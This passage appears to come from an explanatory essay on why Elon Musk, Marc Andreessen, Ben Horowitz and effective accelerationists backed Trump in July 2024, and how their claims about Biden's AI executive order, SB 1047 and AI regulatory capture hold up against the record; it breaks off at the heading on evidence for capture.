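# Tech figures and effective accelerationists who backed Trump in July 2024, and what it meant for AI policy

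## What happened in July 2024, and what part did Elon Musk play?

In July 2024 Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed Donald Trump for president. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, owns the social network X, and founded the AI company xAI in 2023. Andreessen and Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. That same month the Republican Party promised to repeal President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the main federal AI policy then in force. The effective accelerationists, a loose movement on X that wants AI developed as fast as possible, cheered the Republican ticket.

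The main events took twelve days:

- 5 July: Andreessen and Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", their programme for technology startups.
- 8 July: the Republicans released a platform with the promise to repeal Biden's order.
- 11 July: Senator JD Vance of Ohio warned at a Senate hearing that hasty AI rules would protect the big technology companies.
- 13 July: a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him.
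- 15 July: Trump chose Vance, a former venture capitalist, as his running mate.
- 16 July: Andreessen and Horowitz explained their support for Trump on their podcast.

Trump's promise to repeal the order came before the endorsements. He began making it on the campaign trail soon after Biden signed the order, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. AI was a small subject in the campaign. Trump mentioned it once in his 92-minute speech accepting the nomination, to say how much electricity it would need.

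### Effective accelerationism

The movement, e/acc for short, began almost as a joke. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to May 2022, when an anonymous account under the name Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter (now X). The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about dangerous AI. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) described as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Verdon went on to co-found a company called Extropic. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that Andreessen once called the account a "patron saint of techno-optimism", while detractors found it "unhinged".

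In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as beff, argued that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy, that this tendency produced life and intelligence, and that capitalism continues it on the scale of a civilisation. In his view, regulators steer a chaotic system with crude models of it and suppress the variety of experiments that progress comes from. The physics adds little to his case, because nature's tendency in some direction is no reason to push it further that way. But his argument about markets and central control doesn't depend on the thermodynamics, and that argument was the part that mattered in 2024.

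The theory did not require its followers to be Republicans. The New Atlantis reported that a Twitter poll of their politics split about evenly between left and right. The founders accepted some work on making AI reliable, which they regarded as good engineering, but they objected to basing policy on fear.

### What the Biden order did

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 was the part that provoked the investors (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make the Secretary of Commerce collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, what he called dual-use foundation models. These are large, general AI models that could seriously threaten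 security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

Such a company had to keep the government informed about three things. The first was its training plans and how it guarded the training process against sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and how the company protected them. The third was the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what it had done to meet safety objectives.

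Nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be, so Biden used computation as a stand-in until the Commerce Department worked out something better. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre also had to report them, along with their location and total computing power.

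The two numbers are easy to confuse, and the Associated Press report did so when it described the threshold for models as a number of calculations per second. The model threshold is the total number of calculations used in training. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 calculations per second, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower than that and would take longer.

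None of this required developers to get a licence or other permission to train or release a model. If a model did badly in its tests, the company had to report the result and describe its countermeasures, but could then go ahead. The duty was only to disclose, though one can still object to it as a burden or as a first step towards heavier regulation.

Most of the order's other instructions went to the government's own departments. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI models. The Department of Energy was to build tools for judging whether a model could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Commerce was to propose rules requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Regulators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure had to assess how AI might affect those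 sectors. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. That is a fair description of the order as a whole, but companies above the threshold still had requirements to meet.

Two of the eight principles at the start of the order relate to the later dispute. In one, Biden committed his administration to "equity and civil rights" in AI, the kind of language Republicans meant when they complained of left-wing ideas. In the other, he too claimed to support startups, promising a competitive market where small developers could thrive and warning that dominant firms might use their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors.

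### Musk's endorsement and Musk's money

The gunman in Butler opened fire at 6:11 p.m. on Saturday 13 July. A bullet hit Trump's ear. A former fire chief who had come with family was killed in the crowd, and two other people were critically wounded, according to a timeline in Fortune (2024). About 35 minutes after the shots, according to Allen (2024), *Elon Musk Endorses Trump, Calls for Head of Secret Service to Resign*, Musk wrote on X: "I fully endorse President Trump and hope for his rapid recovery." He included a few seconds of video of Trump raising a fist among his bodyguards. At 6:59 Musk added that the last time America had a candidate this tough was Theodore Roosevelt, and he later demanded that the head of the Secret Service resign. The endorsement was Musk's first public one in the race, and his account had 189.5 million followers, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk endorses Trump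 in presidential race, calls him ‘tough’*.

The shooting probably determined when Musk endorsed Trump, but he had chosen his side before it. On the evening before the rally, Bloomberg's *In a striking reversal, Tesla CEO Elon Musk donates to Trump’s reelection* (Jacobs and Allison, 2024) reported that he had already given a "sizable" sum to America PAC. This pro-Trump group was a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend without limit but may not give money to a candidate. FactCheck.org's profile *America PAC* dates the committee to May and Musk's first donations to July, so he must have given in the first twelve days of July. As late as March, he had told the journalist Don Lemon that he did not want to tip the race with money, a remark that *Elon Musk Endorses Donald Trump Following Assassination Attempt at Campaign Rally* (Hendrix, 2024) put next to the endorsement. *It’s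 Official* (Silverman, 2024), an opinion piece hostile to everyone involved, called Musk's backing a fait accompli by the time of the shooting, and the record supports it on this point.

On 15 July the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Musk planned to give America PAC about $45 million a month. National Review reported that Musk responded with a joke about "fake gnus". A week later, he told the psychologist Jordan Peterson in an interview that the report was simply untrue. He said he had created the committee and was contributing to it, but less than reported, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Simply Not True’*.

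Federal filings support Musk's denial of the $45 million monthly figure for the summer, but not for the autumn. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk has given $75 million, so far, to put Donald Trump* (2024) reports that he gave America PAC $75 million from July to the end of September, or $25 million a month. By mid-October the total was more than $118.5 million, so he had given about $43 million in roughly two weeks, nearly the monthly sum he had denied. Year-end filings put his spending on the whole 2024 election at more than $290 million, according to Wright and Leeds-Matthews in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*. That total includes help for other Republicans, but it is far more than the roughly $180 million he would have spent at $45 million a month from mid-July to election day.

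The money went mainly into finding and turning out voters. When Bloomberg broke the story, America PAC had spent $15.8 million, including $13.1 million on field operations, mostly door-knocking. The Federal Election Commission had ruled that spring that super PACs could coordinate such canvassing with a campaign, which made this spending more useful to Trump than it would have been in 2020. The PAC also bought advertisements. One described by FactCheck.org attacked Kamala Harris, who had by then replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, and promised that Trump would end high prices and illegal immigration.

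### Was AI among Musk's reasons?

Musk had also told Lemon that if he endorsed anyone, he would explain exactly why. His post of 13 July included no explanation, but he gave reasons over the following month. AI does not appear in the published accounts of those reasons.

Musk gave his fullest explanation for supporting Trump in an interview with Jordan Peterson on 22 July. According to *Elon Musk denies reported $45 million a month pledge to Trump* (Roytburg, 2024), he praised Trump's courage under fire and said such strength would intimidate America's enemies. He said Republicans stood more than Democrats for meritocracy and for freedom from government, whose rules pile up every year until "everything will be illegal". Asked why he had left the Democrats after years of voting for them, he said they had become the party of censorship. He also complained about a lawsuit in which Biden's Justice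 Department had accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and asylum seekers from applying for jobs. On 12 August, in a live conversation on X, he told Trump that "strength under fire" had played a part in his decision to endorse him (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

Musk's earlier remarks are consistent with this. According to The Hill, he had written in March that he used to vote entirely Democratic and that America now needed a "red wave", meaning a Republican sweep, and he had often attacked diversity programmes. Jacobs and Allison listed many interests: large government contracts, ongoing disputes with federal agencies, and Trump's plans for electric cars and for tariffs on Chinese ones, which would affect Tesla directly. They reported that Musk had been advising Trump on electric vehicles and cryptocurrency. AI does not appear among these interests or topics either.

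Musk wanted fewer regulations in general, but that doesn't imply he wanted fewer AI regulations, because AI was the one technology he had spent years asking governments to regulate. The inference would be sound for Andreessen and Horowitz.

### Musk's own view of AI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks. It called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. This was almost the opposite of what e/acc wanted. Musk did enjoy the movement's jokes, but there is little other evidence that he agreed with it. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) reports that he rated Beff Jezos's memes with three flame emojis.

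The clearest test of Musk's position on AI regulation came six weeks after the endorsement, when California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047. According to Quartz, the bill would require companies that had spent more than $100 million on an AI model, or had trained it above a set amount of computation, to build in safeguards, run safety tests and keep a way to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could sue them if the model caused severe harm. These requirements went well beyond the Biden order's duty to report. On 26 August Musk wrote on X that it was a "tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. He added that he had argued for AI regulation for over twenty years, on the same grounds as for any product that might endanger the public. Fortune (2024) noted that Andreessen opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed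 it in September.

Musk's support for California's AI bill was probably sincere, since he had been calling for AI regulation long before his company xAI existed. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) notes that the bill would have applied to xAI even if he carried out his threat to leave the state. He may also have had a competitive motive, because the bill would have bound OpenAI, which he had helped to found and had since fallen out with, and a latecomer gains from anything that slows the leaders.

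Musk was close to the Republicans on one AI issue, the political values that models express. Since late 2022 he had complained that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be "woke", by which he meant that it gave politically acceptable answers instead of true ones, and he presented xAI's chatbot, Grok, as the alternative. The Republican platform likewise objected to left-wing ideas in AI policy. But someone can share this complaint and also believe that AI might kill everyone, as Musk apparently did. He and the accelerationists backed the same candidate in July 2024 but disagreed about AI risk. The letter he signed and the bill he supported are evidence against reading his endorsement as opposition to AI safety rules.

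### How typical were they?

Silverman wrote that week that Silicon Valley had gone over to Trump entirely. His evidence was a list of perhaps a dozen investors and founders, many of them connected through the early days of the payments company PayPal. They were wealthy and outspoken, and several donated to America PAC, including Antonio Gracias, a private-equity investor, and Doug Leone of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, who each gave at least $1 million.

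*Elon Musk and Bill Ackman quickly endorsed Trump after his assassination attempt* (Wahba, 2024) reports that the heads of several of the largest companies, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple, wished Trump a quick recovery and condemned political violence but did not endorse him. Chief executives have to work with whoever wins and avoid offending half their customers or staff, so their silence is weak evidence of what they privately wanted. The July endorsements came from people who controlled their own firms or funds and were freer to take sides.

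Technology workers have long leaned left, and venture capitalists were once solidly Democratic with a few Republican exceptions, according to Axios' *Trump's new Silicon Valley backers* (2024). In 2024 those exceptions became more numerous and much more visible. After Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July and Harris took his place, other investors formed VCs for Kamala to support her.

The three men's donations are better documented than the industry's leanings, and they were very unequal. Filings show that Musk gave $75 million to one pro-Trump super PAC, while Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to another. Musk therefore contributed about 94 per cent of the $80 million total. Andreessen and Horowitz, who unlike Musk gave AI policy as a reason for backing Trump, contributed the other 6 per cent.

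## Why did Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorse Trump?

In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz gave three main reasons for backing Trump: Biden's proposed tax on investment gains, AI regulation, and the treatment of cryptocurrency. Andreessen said the tax had finally persuaded him. By December, he was telling interviewers that meetings with Biden's officials about AI had played a decisive part. The July account deserves more weight because he gave it at the time, and the later one relies on claims that no other participant has publicly confirmed.

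### The Little Tech Agenda

The two men published their written case eleven days before they endorsed anyone. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to the incumbents, the big established companies of Big Tech. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, argued in these steps:

- America led the twentieth century in technology, wealth and military power, and each of these supports the other two.
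- Startups have always been at the front of American technology, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX.
- Incumbents have more money, more customers and better-known brands than startups. They can also turn the government against newcomers by pressing for rules that only a large firm can meet. This is regulatory capture: established firms shape the rules so that the rules protect them.
- Captured markets stagnate. Productivity has grown more slowly since the 1970s than before, in spite of computers and the internet, and in a slow economy politics becomes a fight over shares.
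- Big companies show up in Washington and startups don't, so someone has to defend startups there.

They then listed six complaints against the government:

1. Agencies were using investigations and threats to hobble the blockchain industry, which builds cryptocurrencies and related products.
2. Agencies were getting permission to do the same to AI.
3. Agencies were pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they disliked.
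4. Agencies were stopping big companies from buying startups.
5. The government favoured incumbents when it bought for defence and intelligence.
6. The government had proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that the owner has not sold.

Andreessen and Horowitz devoted one sentence of their complaints to AI. They mentioned it twice more as an opportunity, in factories and in weapons, but did not mention AI safety or the Biden order. In *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Lopatto compares their complaint about AI with two examples of ordinary consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission had warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI could do, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders to give real reasons when an AI model refused someone credit.

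The complaints also fit the theory rather badly. Only the fifth plainly describes incumbents benefiting from government at the expense of startups. The fourth is close to the opposite, since an agency that stops Google from buying a young rival is restraining Google. Blocking such sales may lead to fewer startups, because people found and fund them partly in the hope of selling to a big company, but that argument is about investors' returns and has little to do with capture.

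Andreessen and Horowitz said they would support or oppose politicians "regardless of party". Andreessen's history makes this believable. He is on record as backing Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

### The podcast of 16 July

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their podcast (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Horowitz apologised to his mother and said Trump was the right choice for Little Tech. Andreessen conceded that most voters would find their concerns "subsidiary".

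He was firm that the tax proposal had mattered most to him. He called it "the final straw for me", Hetzner reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. Americans normally pay tax on an asset's gain when they sell it. The two men said the plan would make people worth more than $100 million pay 25 per cent each year on gains they had not yet cashed in.

Suppose a founder owns 40 per cent of a startup and nothing else. Investors value the company at $250 million, so her stake is worth $100 million. A year later a new investor buys in at a valuation of $500 million. Ignoring the small dilution from the new shares, her stake is now worth $200 million, a paper gain of $100 million. She owes 25 per cent of that gain, or $25 million, in tax. She doesn't have the cash, so she must sell an eighth of her shares, which is 5 per cent of the company. If the valuation then falls back to $250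 million, the gain is gone and her remaining 35 per cent is worth $87.5 million, which is $12.5 million less than she started with.

Andreessen concluded that nobody would start a company when Google would pay them well in cash. A founder in this position would face a real difficulty, although a rule that let her pay when she sold would remove most of it. Most founders never hold a stake worth $100 million. Andreessen's claim that venture capital "just ends" therefore also depended on a prediction that politicians would keep lowering the threshold and raising the rate. The proposal was the final straw, although Horowitz said on the podcast that it probably wouldn't get through. Both men, as billionaires, would have had to pay the tax.

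On crypto, which Horowitz called "probably the most emotional topic", they accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, of trying to crush the industry with repeated lawsuits. Hetzner points out that they omitted context, especially the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX, whose collapse in 2022 prompted much of the scrutiny. Lopatto adds that one of the SEC's best-known crypto cases, against Ripple Labs, dates from Trump's first term.

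### The claims about AI

Andreessen said the Biden order would set up an "OPEC of AI", and Horowitz said Little Tech would be "snuffed out". But OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, limits how much oil its members sell, whereas the Biden order only made companies report to the government and did not limit their output. Lopatto cites Biden's technology adviser Arati Prabhakar as saying that no existing model was above the reporting threshold. In an interview, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan said some chief executives had estimated that sharing their test results took one employee one day.

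The text of the order doesn't support Andreessen's claim that the cartel would exist "straight out of the gate". It would have been reasonable to object that, although few firms could afford to reach the threshold in 2024, more would as computing got cheaper.

Andreessen also said officials had told him that the government classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and would do the same to any area of mathematics that took AI in a bad direction. He called his quotation "verbatim" and said he could not tolerate the possibility that linear algebra might become a state secret. Horowitz retold the story in a February 2026 interview, published as *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). In his version, he raised the subject himself by arguing that regulating AI models amounts to outlawing mathematics. An official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and mentioned nuclear physics in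 the 1940s.

Horowitz describes an official who, when provoked, asserted a power that the government has, while Andreessen describes one who announced an intention to use it. Either answer would have been foolish, but only Andreessen's version amounts to a policy, and the Biden order contained no provision for classifying mathematics.

### The dinner with Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz spent much of the podcast talking about who would meet them. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reproduces long passages of it. They had met Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, which is much more access than most investors get. But they had tried and failed to see Biden. They had also asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, the head of the SEC, and had tried to reach him through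 his former office mate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Trump, by contrast, had dinner with them for three hours at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. Andreessen said this was ten days before they recorded, so it took place in the first week of July, around the time they published their agenda. Horowitz was also friendly with Trump's daughter Ivanka, whose children had just been at his house.

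Trump told Andreessen and Horowitz at dinner that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would. Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs’ Populist*, compared this with Trump's remark in February that AI was "the most dangerous thing out there of anything". Trump apparently still feared AI but now had a reason to go ahead anyway. Horowitz thought this simple view was more correct than the "very complicated model" he found in Biden's White House. He said government should regulate problems once they appear, and compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars in case somebody built one that went 500 miles an hour. The comparison would fit a ban on large models, but Biden had not proposed one.

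Techdirt argued in 2026 that the real motive was access. It quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, who was asked why his peers had been so angry with Biden and said, "Because Biden didn't return their calls," though he was speaking about investors in general. Techdirt also found no public objection from Andreessen or Horowitz when Trump's administration held back powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI that year. Their silence gives some reason to doubt that their AI argument was sincere, but people who depend on access also have a motive to keep quiet about policies they dislike. Trump had already been promising for months to repeal Biden's AI order, so Techdirt's suggestion that the dinner led him to rewrite his platform doesn't hold for AI.

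### How the story changed

After Trump won, Andreessen gave a different account of his decision. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in November 2024 that he had attended "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in" that spring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, an opinion piece that takes his side. He said officials had told him that two or three companies would build AI under government control and that nobody should bother to start another. When Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

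In December, Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that the May meetings were "absolutely horrifying" and that officials had said outright not to fund AI startups, as TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported. In another account, which Klein played to Buchanan, he described this as the plan for Biden's second term and added that the days of writing code and releasing it on the internet were over.

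Part of this was already there in July, when Andreessen said on the podcast that Biden's approach would make two or three companies into permanent monopolies. But Horowitz described the officials then as believing that "only a few companies will be able to field big models", which is a forecast about cost. By November, the claim was that officials would not permit anyone else to succeed. Reports of the July podcast don't mention an instruction to stop funding AI startups, and it is hard to see why the two men would have left out their best evidence in an episode about Biden's hostility to startups. Discretion doesn't explain the omission, because they were happy to quote officials on mathematics.

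Andreessen's position had also changed by then. He told Weiss he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and had helped interview candidates for the new administration. A story that Biden had planned to strangle AI startups was useful in that setting.

Two people with relevant knowledge have responded to Andreessen on the record. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had been in rooms with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything like a plan to let only a few of them build AI. Altman was not describing Andreessen's meetings, but OpenAI would have been an obvious member of any cartel, so he should have heard of one. He also had little to gain by defending Biden, since he was about to give $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

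Buchanan told Klein he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He did not say whether anyone had used the words Andreessen reported. Instead he pointed to the administration's record: the Biden order's section on competition, a memo directing agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors, and a report from about July 2024 that found no evidence yet for restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The report is the most useful of these, because a government that had decided in May to end the free release of AI code is unlikely to have published the opposite conclusion that summer.

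Buchanan also said that the economics of AI were pushing the industry towards big companies, and that the administration had pushed the other way. An official who believed that only two or three firms could afford the largest models might well have said so bluntly to a venture capitalist, and added that the government would watch those firms closely. Andreessen could have mistaken this forecast for a threat. This is a guess, but it fits both the July account and Buchanan's answer without requiring anyone to have lied.

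The story resurfaced in March 2026, during a dispute between Trump's administration and the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, commented "True" on a clip of the Weiss interview and wrote that the Biden staff responsible had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group that shares his view, reported that his post had nearly 60 million views. Sacks offered no new evidence, and where officials work in 2026 is not evidence of what they told Andreessen in 2024.

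Andreessen's central claim remains unverified. He has not said which officials spoke, no notes or recordings have been released, and nobody else who was present has publicly confirmed the instruction about startups. The number of meetings is also uncertain.

### Self-interest and belief

Five days before the endorsement, the political scientist Karpf (2024) called the agenda "just a VC wish list" in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. In his view, a16z wants whatever raises the value of its portfolio: light rules for crypto and AI, government contracts, low taxes on investors, and freedom to sell startups to the big companies it complains about.

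Henry Farrell, who studies international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, disagreed slightly. In a discussion published as *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump* (Hendrix, 2024), he accepted that much of the agenda was plain lobbying but thought its authors believed it. In his account, they see the entrepreneur as the hero of human progress and anyone in the way as an enemy, and he heard real hurt in their complaints about officials who wouldn't meet them. Karpf, on the same panel, agreed that the worldview was genuine but preferred to focus on their financial interests because he didn't think much of the ideas.

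a16z had a large financial stake in crypto and AI. Lopatto reports that it had started a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022 and set aside $2.25 billion for AI. Its AI holdings included Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral AI, Character.AI and a stake in OpenAI, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta. The OpenAI stake and the Meta board seat complicate Karpf's account a little, because rules that entrenched a few large AI companies might have made part of the portfolio more valuable, although most of a venture firm's investments are in companies that are not yet large.

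The firm's political spending suggests crypto mattered more to it than AI. Karpf counted nearly $50 million in a16z donations to political action committees (PACs) by July 2024, most of it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main PAC. The Free Press puts Andreessen's own donations to pro-Trump super PACs at at least $4.5 million, and Fortune (2024) had reported that these would be personal, not the firm's. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, puts spending by the firm and its founders in the 2026 midterm cycle at $115 million.

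Farrell is probably right that the belief was sincere, at least about AI. Andreessen already had reason to oppose Biden's AI policy before the meetings that supposedly alarmed him. He had published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023, four months before the Biden order and almost a year before the meetings. Farrell summarised his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of the same year as holding that people who impede AI are in effect guilty of murder, because of the lives it would have saved.

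Sincere belief in startups doesn't explain which issues Andreessen and Horowitz chose to fight on. Their agenda had also asked for more high-skilled immigration, on which Trump was plainly the worse candidate. Lopatto reports that Trump's first administration refused almost 25 per cent of applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use, in the 2018 fiscal year, up from about 13 per cent the year before. By 2022, after courts had thrown out several of his rules, the rate was 2 per cent. If startups keep America strong, losing their engineers should matter at least as much as a tax that probably wouldn't pass. In the podcast, they mentioned immigration only once, to say that Trump had turned his head towards a chart about it when the gunman fired.

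## Why did effective accelerationists call AI safety a route to regulatory capture, and were they right?

Effective accelerationists argued that the big AI companies were talking up the dangers of AI to get rules that would shut out their competitors. This can happen, and in 2023 OpenAI gave them reason to suspect it. But the argument fits the main AI rules of 2024 badly, because they applied only to the largest models and most of the big developers opposed the strictest of them.

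The argument has five steps:

1. Large AI companies warn politicians that AI is dangerous.
2. They ask for rules and help to write them.
3. Compliance costs every firm about the same, so large companies can afford it and startups can't.
4. Startups give up. So do open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and often earn nothing from them.
5. The large companies keep the market.

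### Where the argument came from

The best-known version of this argument, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, June 2023), divided the people who wanted AI rules into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit. The Bootleggers were chief executives hoping for "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In his account, the Baptists provide the cover and the Bootleggers get the rules they want. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were too big to fail. The same banks then grew much larger, but this is weak evidence because he didn't show that they would have grown less without the law.

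Andreessen took the labels "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who coined them in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. *Bootleggers and Baptists* used the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, bootleggers support them because the bars compete with them, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. Andreessen used national Prohibition in the 1920s as his example instead, which changes the argument little.

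A bootlegger profits by breaking the law that closes the bars, whereas OpenAI or Google would have to obey the AI rules they had asked for. They would gain only if the cost of compliance hurt their rivals more than it hurt them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes this mechanism as "raising their rivals' costs".

Andreessen also stretched the term "Bootlegger" by saying that anyone paid by a university, think tank or campaign group to criticise AI was probably one. A salary is a motive, but it doesn't protect anybody from competition. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed the link behind the remark about universities and found a project by researchers already at Stanford that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

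Andreessen wanted big companies and startups alike to build AI as fast as they could, provided the big ones were not "allowed to achieve regulatory capture", as The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes him. His firm, a16z, later credited his essay when it accused safety groups of helping to entrench incumbents.

### What a fixed cost does

If a safety rule cost every AI company $2 million a year in testers, lawyers and paperwork, a startup with revenue of $5 million would spend 40 per cent of it on compliance, while an incumbent with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.004 per cent. An open-source group with no revenue couldn't pay at all.

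If the same rule applied only to companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model, the startup would pay nothing. A newcomer above that threshold would still pay $2 million, but this would add at most 2 per cent to its training costs, and a company that can raise $100 million can raise the extra $2 million.

Yandle thought regulators preferred simple rules that applied to everyone, because such rules are easier to enforce and leave regulators fewer decisions to get wrong. The capture argument is strong against those rules but much weaker against rules with a high threshold, which both the Biden order and SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, had.

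Requiring a licence threatens competition more than requiring reports does. An official can refuse a licence to a company that could easily afford to comply, and incumbents may influence the conditions for getting one.

### Who made the argument in July 2024

JD Vance made the regulatory capture argument four days before Trump chose him as running mate. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July, he first said that he had safety worries, such as chatbots that help predators reach children. He then said that concerns like this were being used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have", according to the U.S. Senate's record of the hearing. He said that chief executives of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. If Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents",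 he argued, it would benefit those companies and not consumers.

Vance was questioning Morgan Reed, who represented a trade association of app developers. Reed agreed with him and called this normal behaviour for any company with "significant compliance resources". Neither man named a company or a proposed AI rule. Reed had given a concrete example earlier in the hearing, but it concerned privacy law. He said small firms found it "soul crushing" to deal with a different law in each state, and that a multinational could manage it far more easily.

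Vance's remarks spread on X after he joined Trump's ticket. VentureBeat reported that Brian Chau posted a passage from them. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit that supports open-source AI. Bindu Reddy, head of the AI company Abacus AI, wrote "Vance NAILS IT!" and added that the solution was of course open source. Dan Barrett, who had founded the startup Smashing, said he might vote for Trump and Vance because of Vance's views on AI rules.

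Tetsuo, an account that described itself as effective accelerationist, credited Vance with the line "The solution is open source." Vance did not say this in his exchange with Reed. The line seems to come from a March 2024 post on X in which he proposed open source as the solution to left-wing bias in AI models.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a fuller version of this argument at the end of July. In the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that AI companies exaggerate the danger, place former employees in the government to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture" and argued that the rules would enrich consultants, protect incumbents and drive innovation to China.

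Cruz preferred narrow laws, such as his own bill to make platforms take down faked sexual images of real people. That bill would also have imposed compliance costs that a large platform could bear more easily than a small one, but he evidently thought the benefit justified them. Supporters of AI safety rules made the same judgement about a different harm, so their real disagreement with Cruz was over how serious that harm was.

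### The complaint about left-wing views

According to 404 Media's *AI Maxers Thrilled with Trump’s Vice President Pick JD Vance*, accelerationists and Vance both believed that big companies promote regulation that benefits them as incumbents, and that those companies and the government were trying to build left-wing ideology into AI. People often made both complaints together, but either could be true without the other. Exempting startups from a rule, for example, would address only the first.

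In a separate part of his essay, on ideology, Andreessen warned that a "thought police" would control what AI may say, as he believed had already happened on social media. He put this under the heading of "AI alignment", which he took to mean preventing social harms such as hate speech. Most safety researchers use the term for the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, including not harming people. A developer could solve that problem for a model with any political leaning.

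The second complaint had some basis in the Biden order, which included language about equity, but almost none in SB 1047. That bill dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, not with the opinions a model expresses.

### The dispute over Gray Swan

In July 2024 Dan Hendrycks publicly launched Gray Swan, a startup selling tools that test AI systems for risks. He also directed the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The bill would have made developers hire outside auditors. Critics of the bill said that Gray Swan might get the work, which made Hendrycks look like a safety advocate who stood to profit from regulation.

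Hendrycks gave up his shares. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs.

The critics had found a real conflict of interest, and Hendrycks was right to end it by giving up his shares. But an auditor gains when more companies have to buy audits, which is different from an AI company shutting out its rivals. The case for the bill also didn't depend on whether he owned the shares.

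### Evidence for capture

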